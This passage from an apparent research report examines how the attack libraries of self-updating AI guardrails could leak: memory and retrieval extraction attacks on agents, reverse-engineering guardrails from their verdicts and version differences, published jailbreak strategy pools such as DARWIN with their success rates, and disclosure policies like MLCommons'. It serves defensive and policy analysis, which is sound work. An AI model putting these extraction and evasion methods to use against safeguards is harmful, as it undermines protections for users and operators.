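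An operator should check which account matches the code before turning the loop on. Raw prompts could include unpublished jailbreaks. They could also include many ordinary customers' messages, because the loop saves harmless prompts whenever the output check raises a false alarm. A leak would then expose those customers as well as the attacks.

### Getting a system to reveal what it stores

An attacker might be able to steal stored text without breaking into the database. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) tested whether ordinary users could extract it from two AI agents, one that helps clinicians search health records and one that shops online. Each agent had a memory of 200 earlier requests. For every new request, the health agent retrieved four similar ones as examples and the shopping agent retrieved three. The attack prompts asked the agent to return those examples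 in a way that fitted its normal work.

Thirty prompts recovered 50 of the 200 stored requests from the health agent and 26 from the shopping agent. More than 80% of the prompts obtained every record the agent had retrieved. Recovery was limited mainly because different prompts often retrieved the same records.

The memory's design strongly affected how much leaked. The health agent leaked 50 records when it compared requests by spelling and 20 when it compared them by meaning. A larger memory usually leaked more records but a smaller share of the total. The health agent leaked 31 of 50 stored requests in one test and 59 of 500 in another. The attackers did not need to know how the retrieval worked, though knowing it generally helped them reach more records.

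Defences exist for this kind of attack. Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, tested six extraction attacks on systems that look up documents and pass them to a language model to write the answer. The documents included medical conversations and company emails.

| Defence | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
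| Request filter | A language model rejects requests that appear to seek stored text | Misses IKEA, an attack that asks ordinary-looking questions |
| Similarity threshold | The system retrieves only documents close in meaning to the request | A strict threshold also withholds documents that legitimate users need |
| Protective instruction | The operator tells the model not to reveal raw or private text | Works less well against IKEA |
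| Summaries | The model summarises documents instead of copying them | A summary can still contain the sensitive information |

The similarity threshold gave the strongest protection overall, but its effect depended on the attack. For DGEA, the broadest-ranging attack, it cut the share of retrieved documents that were new to the attacker from 60.9% to 24.0%. For the IKEA attack, that share rose from 24.5% to 31.3%, probably because the threshold removed more repeated documents than new ones.

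Neither study attacked a guardrail, so their success rates do not measure how easily someone could extract a guardrail's attack library. Most guardrails also return only a verdict, which gives an attacker much less information than an assistant's written answer. In GuardrailAgent, the tool that checks stored prompts returns a similarity score, so the model making the decision may never see the prompts. Chang and colleagues tried adding hidden instructions to jailbreaks to confuse that model, and found none that reliably changed its decisions. They tested whether an attacker could get past the check, not whether the system would reveal its library.

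Other designs could expose more. One defence that Peng and colleagues tested adds a reminder to the user's prompt, based on known attacks. Because the model that reads the reminder also replies to the user, an attacker could ask it to repeat the reminder. The reminder would reveal a short description rather than the whole collection of attacks, but it might still show what the defence looks for.

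An attacker might also extract information through a tool. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) studies agents that combine long-term memory with outside tools. The attacker uses a tool's output to make the agent retrieve memories and send them to a tool the attacker controls. A defence that reads papers and datasets from strangers could receive hostile instructions in a similar way. The attacker would still need a way to get the library out, so the component that reads outside material should not be able to both search the library and contact arbitrary servers.

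### What an attacker can learn from the verdicts

Users can see when a guardrail blocks their request, so every block reveals something about the guardrail. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) proposes using these decisions to train a copy of the guardrail that the attacker can study privately.

Giving a reason with the verdict could reveal more than the verdict alone. Sangfor's alert console shows staff the guardrail's reasoning beside a blocked prompt, which helps them investigate. If the service also showed users this reasoning, an attacker could see which part of a prompt to change.

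This is an inference, because the available experiments do not compare verdicts with and without reasons. The nearest evidence comes from DARWIN, whose attacker studies failed attempts and revises its strategies. When Qi and colleagues removed that step and ran the attack against YuFeng-XGuard, another guardrail, the success rate fell from 99.2% to 90.0% and the average number of attempts rose from 3.7 to 12.2. Learning from failures therefore helped the attacker, but the test does not measure how much a written explanation would add. AISI's testers saw the reasoning of OpenAI's monitor, but they also had great freedom to adapt, so their success can't be attributed to the reasoning alone.

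Hiding every reason for a block would make it harder for legitimate users to challenge mistakes. A reasonable compromise is to tell users that a safeguard blocked the request, give them a way to appeal, and show the detailed reasoning only to staff.

An attacker could also learn what an update targeted by sending the same prompts to the old and new versions of a guardrail and comparing the verdicts. Suppose the attacker has 100 known techniques and writes 20 prompts for each. If the old version blocks 3 of the 20 prompts for one technique, the new version blocks 18, and the results for the other techniques hardly change, the update probably targeted that technique. The attacker would then know what had worked on the old version and might still work on customers who have not updated. This too is an inference, and the numbers are invented.

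Some normal release practices would make it easier for an attacker to compare old and new versions. Cisco runs both side by side while it moves customers across, and Oracle lets customers stay on an old version. If a guardrail is downloadable, an attacker can save each version and keep it permanently.

Comparing a guardrail before and after retraining would reveal less to an attacker than a software patch does. A patch shows the repaired lines of code, while a retrained guardrail contains only changed weights that are hard to interpret. The attacker would have to guess the technique and test it, so an unpublished attack would be difficult to discover this way. Published signatures would be easier for attackers to use, because anyone can read the phrases they match.

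### What developers publish

The most complete leak may be a deliberate release of test data. Sangfor's researchers released nine test sets with *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*. Six come mainly from customers' traffic and contain 5,231 harmful and 4,288 harmless cases in total. The other three contain 1,529 attacks rebuilt from published methods. The paper removes actionable details from its worked examples of classical-Chinese rewriting, but the public test sets contain the cases behind its scores.

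Sangfor's guardrail had missed many of the harmful cases from traffic, so those cases have already got past a commercial product. But more than a third are false claims about territory, which would not help anyone with a weapon or a cyberattack. The classical-Chinese and mathematical collections are more sensitive because someone could reuse the disguises for other requests.

DARWIN's release gives an attacker much more than a list of ideas already on the internet. Qi and colleagues published the code, the trained guardrail and all 200 strategies. In their tests on HarmBench, the full attack succeeded on 78.2% of requests against Claude Sonnet 4.6 within 60 attempts. A program that chose at random from 200 strategies gathered by external search succeeded on 25.2%. Part of the difference comes from how DARWIN selects and combines strategies, but the release includes that code too.

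The trained guardrail provides some protection in return, but only to people who use it and keep it current. Once DARWIN-Attack's pool had grown to 150 strategies, it had an 84% success rate against the guardrail saved when the pool held 50. If a developer publishes new strategies with each update, customers still on an older version could be worse off than if the developer had published nothing.

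MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, made the opposite choice in October 2026. Its *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, with known jailbreak techniques. MLCommons published each model's overall grade, combined results for each kind of harm and attack, the scoring rules, and the judge's measured error rates, but withheld the exact prompts, the names of the specific attacks, the code that applied them, and the detailed results for each model.

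MLCommons treated each decision to publish as irreversible, because nobody can withdraw information once others have copied it. It judged each item by the worst harm it could realistically cause, considering factors such as the severity of that harm, whether the information had a lawful use, and whether an attacker's main obstacle was knowledge or physical materials. It keeps the complete records for authorised auditors and trusted researchers.

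MLCommons wanted secrecy both to prevent misuse and to stop developers from training on the test prompts. It also withheld some results because they were too uncertain, as it had only 24 starting prompts for each kind of harm and the judge's error rate was still above target.

Zhang and colleagues recommend similar care with attack libraries. They advise treating prompts, logs and memory records as sensitive, removing dangerous details before release, limiting access, and warning affected developers before publishing widely. Their paper withholds successful prompts and harmful answers but links to a copy of the MemoAttack code. This does more to keep particular attacks from leaking than to stop someone from building a new library.

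### Whether a leak matters after the attack is blocked

One argument for a looser policy is that a self-updating system stores attacks in order to block them, so its library soon becomes a list of attacks that no longer work. This is a good argument for some leaks, depending on when they happen and where else the attacks work.

If the attack library leaks before the defence is updated, it may contain attacks that still succeed. Even Sangfor's fast updates take most of a day, and Cisco's new classifiers take longer. The library can also contain attacks that the defence never learned, such as the one in a less common language that Sangfor's system failed on twice.

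The fix must also keep working. A guardrail that blocks a stored prompt may miss a reworded version, as Peng and colleagues found when they tested unseen variants. Later changes to a model can also bring back old weaknesses. For example, the attack success rate against Claude Fable 5 rose after a point release. MemoAttack can exploit such regressions because it keeps some methods that have stopped working well and occasionally retries them.

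Even a lasting fix protects only the products that receive it. Sangfor's researchers tested their updated guardrail and several others on the three collections they had rebuilt from published attacks. The table converts the F1 scores into the share of attacks that each guardrail missed:

| Collection | Sangfor, after six updates | Qwen3Guard-8B | YuFeng-XGuard-8B | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
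| Classical Chinese | 11% | 56% | 34% | 45% |
| Role-play | 6% | 6% | 6% | 73% |
| Disguised as mathematics | 14% | 16% | 28% | 54% |

An attacker with the classical-Chinese collection could get few of its prompts past Sangfor's guardrail but about half past two of the others. The protected model may still refuse a prompt that gets past its guardrail. But FAR.AI found equally uneven protection among complete deployed models, so a technique that one developer has blocked may still work against another's model.

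Open-weight models are a further problem because their developers cannot update every copy. In the MLCommons tests, known jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers across the eight models from 11.1% to 18.7%. The average increase among the three smaller models was about 21 percentage points, though three models are too few to generalise from.

The comparison with software also fails here, because the owner of a vulnerable web server normally wants to install the patch, while someone running an open-weight model to get harmful answers has good reason to keep the weaker version. But that person can also retrain the model to stop refusing, so a leaked jailbreak may save only a little effort. The leak matters more when a company offers an open-weight model as a service, because outside users cannot retrain the model, and they depend on the company to keep its safeguards current.

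A leak does the most harm when the library contains unpublished methods, good test results or attacks that still work on other products. It would do less harm with much of GuardrailAgent's starting library, where the attacks are already well known and easy to find. Since one library can hold both kinds of material, operators should set access rules for each entry rather than for the whole library.

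### What openness gives defenders

Restricting attack data also has drawbacks. Researchers cannot fully check a company's results without the test cases, and a small developer may have no red team to produce its own. Sangfor's researchers released their datasets partly because papers on new attacks rarely include data for testing defences.

Secrecy can also protect a company's reputation more than the public. The confidentiality agreements in some jailbreak bounty programmes make it harder for researchers to warn other developers, and an outsider cannot tell whether a withheld result is dangerous or just embarrassing. Controlled access helps only if the reviewers are independent. So far a member organisation has reviewed MLCommons' attack code, and contributors to the benchmark include staff of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA, which build models. Reviewers with no connection to those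 companies would make the results more convincing.

Publishing more detail can help people who respond to harm. Child-safety experts told MLCommons that publishing each model's results on child sexual exploitation would be valuable to organisations working against it. MLCommons expects to publish those results in later versions, once it can include margins of error.

### Sharing protection without sharing every prompt

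Defenders can share several things besides the original prompts. The table describes what each would probably offer, based on how the methods work rather than on a direct comparison:

| What a defender shares | What another defender could block | What an attacker could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompts | Copies, and variants after further training | Attacks ready to try elsewhere |
| A description of the technique, without the harmful request | Variants, after generating examples | The method, which a skilled person could rebuild |
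| A fingerprint of the exact wording (a hash) | Exact copies only | Almost nothing, unless they already have the prompt |
| An embedding | Close variations, if both defenders use the same embedding model | Some information about the subject and style |
| A trained detector | Whatever the detector recognises | Which prompts get past it, through unlimited private testing |

Ways of sharing defences that reveal less about attacks often also protect less against them. A hash of an attack prompt is safe to share widely, but an attacker can evade it by changing one character. A detector catches more attacks, but anyone who downloads it can test prompts against it without the developer seeing the attempts. If the developer kept the detector on its own server, it could log and limit those attempts, but other companies would have to send the developer their users' prompts.

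Redaction works best against casual misuse. Removing the request for a dangerous substance from a jailbreak leaves behind the disguise, which attackers can reuse. FAR.AI's researchers rebuilt public techniques without the original wording, and a determined attacker could do the same with a redacted report. Operators should therefore restrict detailed descriptions of unfixed techniques, even those that contain no harmful request.

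Giving each user a separate memory would limit the extraction attacks on the health and shopping agents, but it wouldn't suit a guardrail, which needs to use one person's attack to protect everyone else. A guardrail can instead keep a shared library that users can't read. Within the system, only the matching software needs the stored prompts, and it can return a score or verdict to the other components. Analysts may need the full text, but customer-support staff usually do not.

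Delaying publication gives developers time to test and protect other products. The delay should end when fixes are ready or after a fixed period, whichever comes first, so that a slow company can't keep a technique secret indefinitely. A sensible order would be to send full prompts to affected developers immediately, share hashes with a wider group, and publish a general description after testing reworded attacks. Material with no safe public use could remain available only to auditors.
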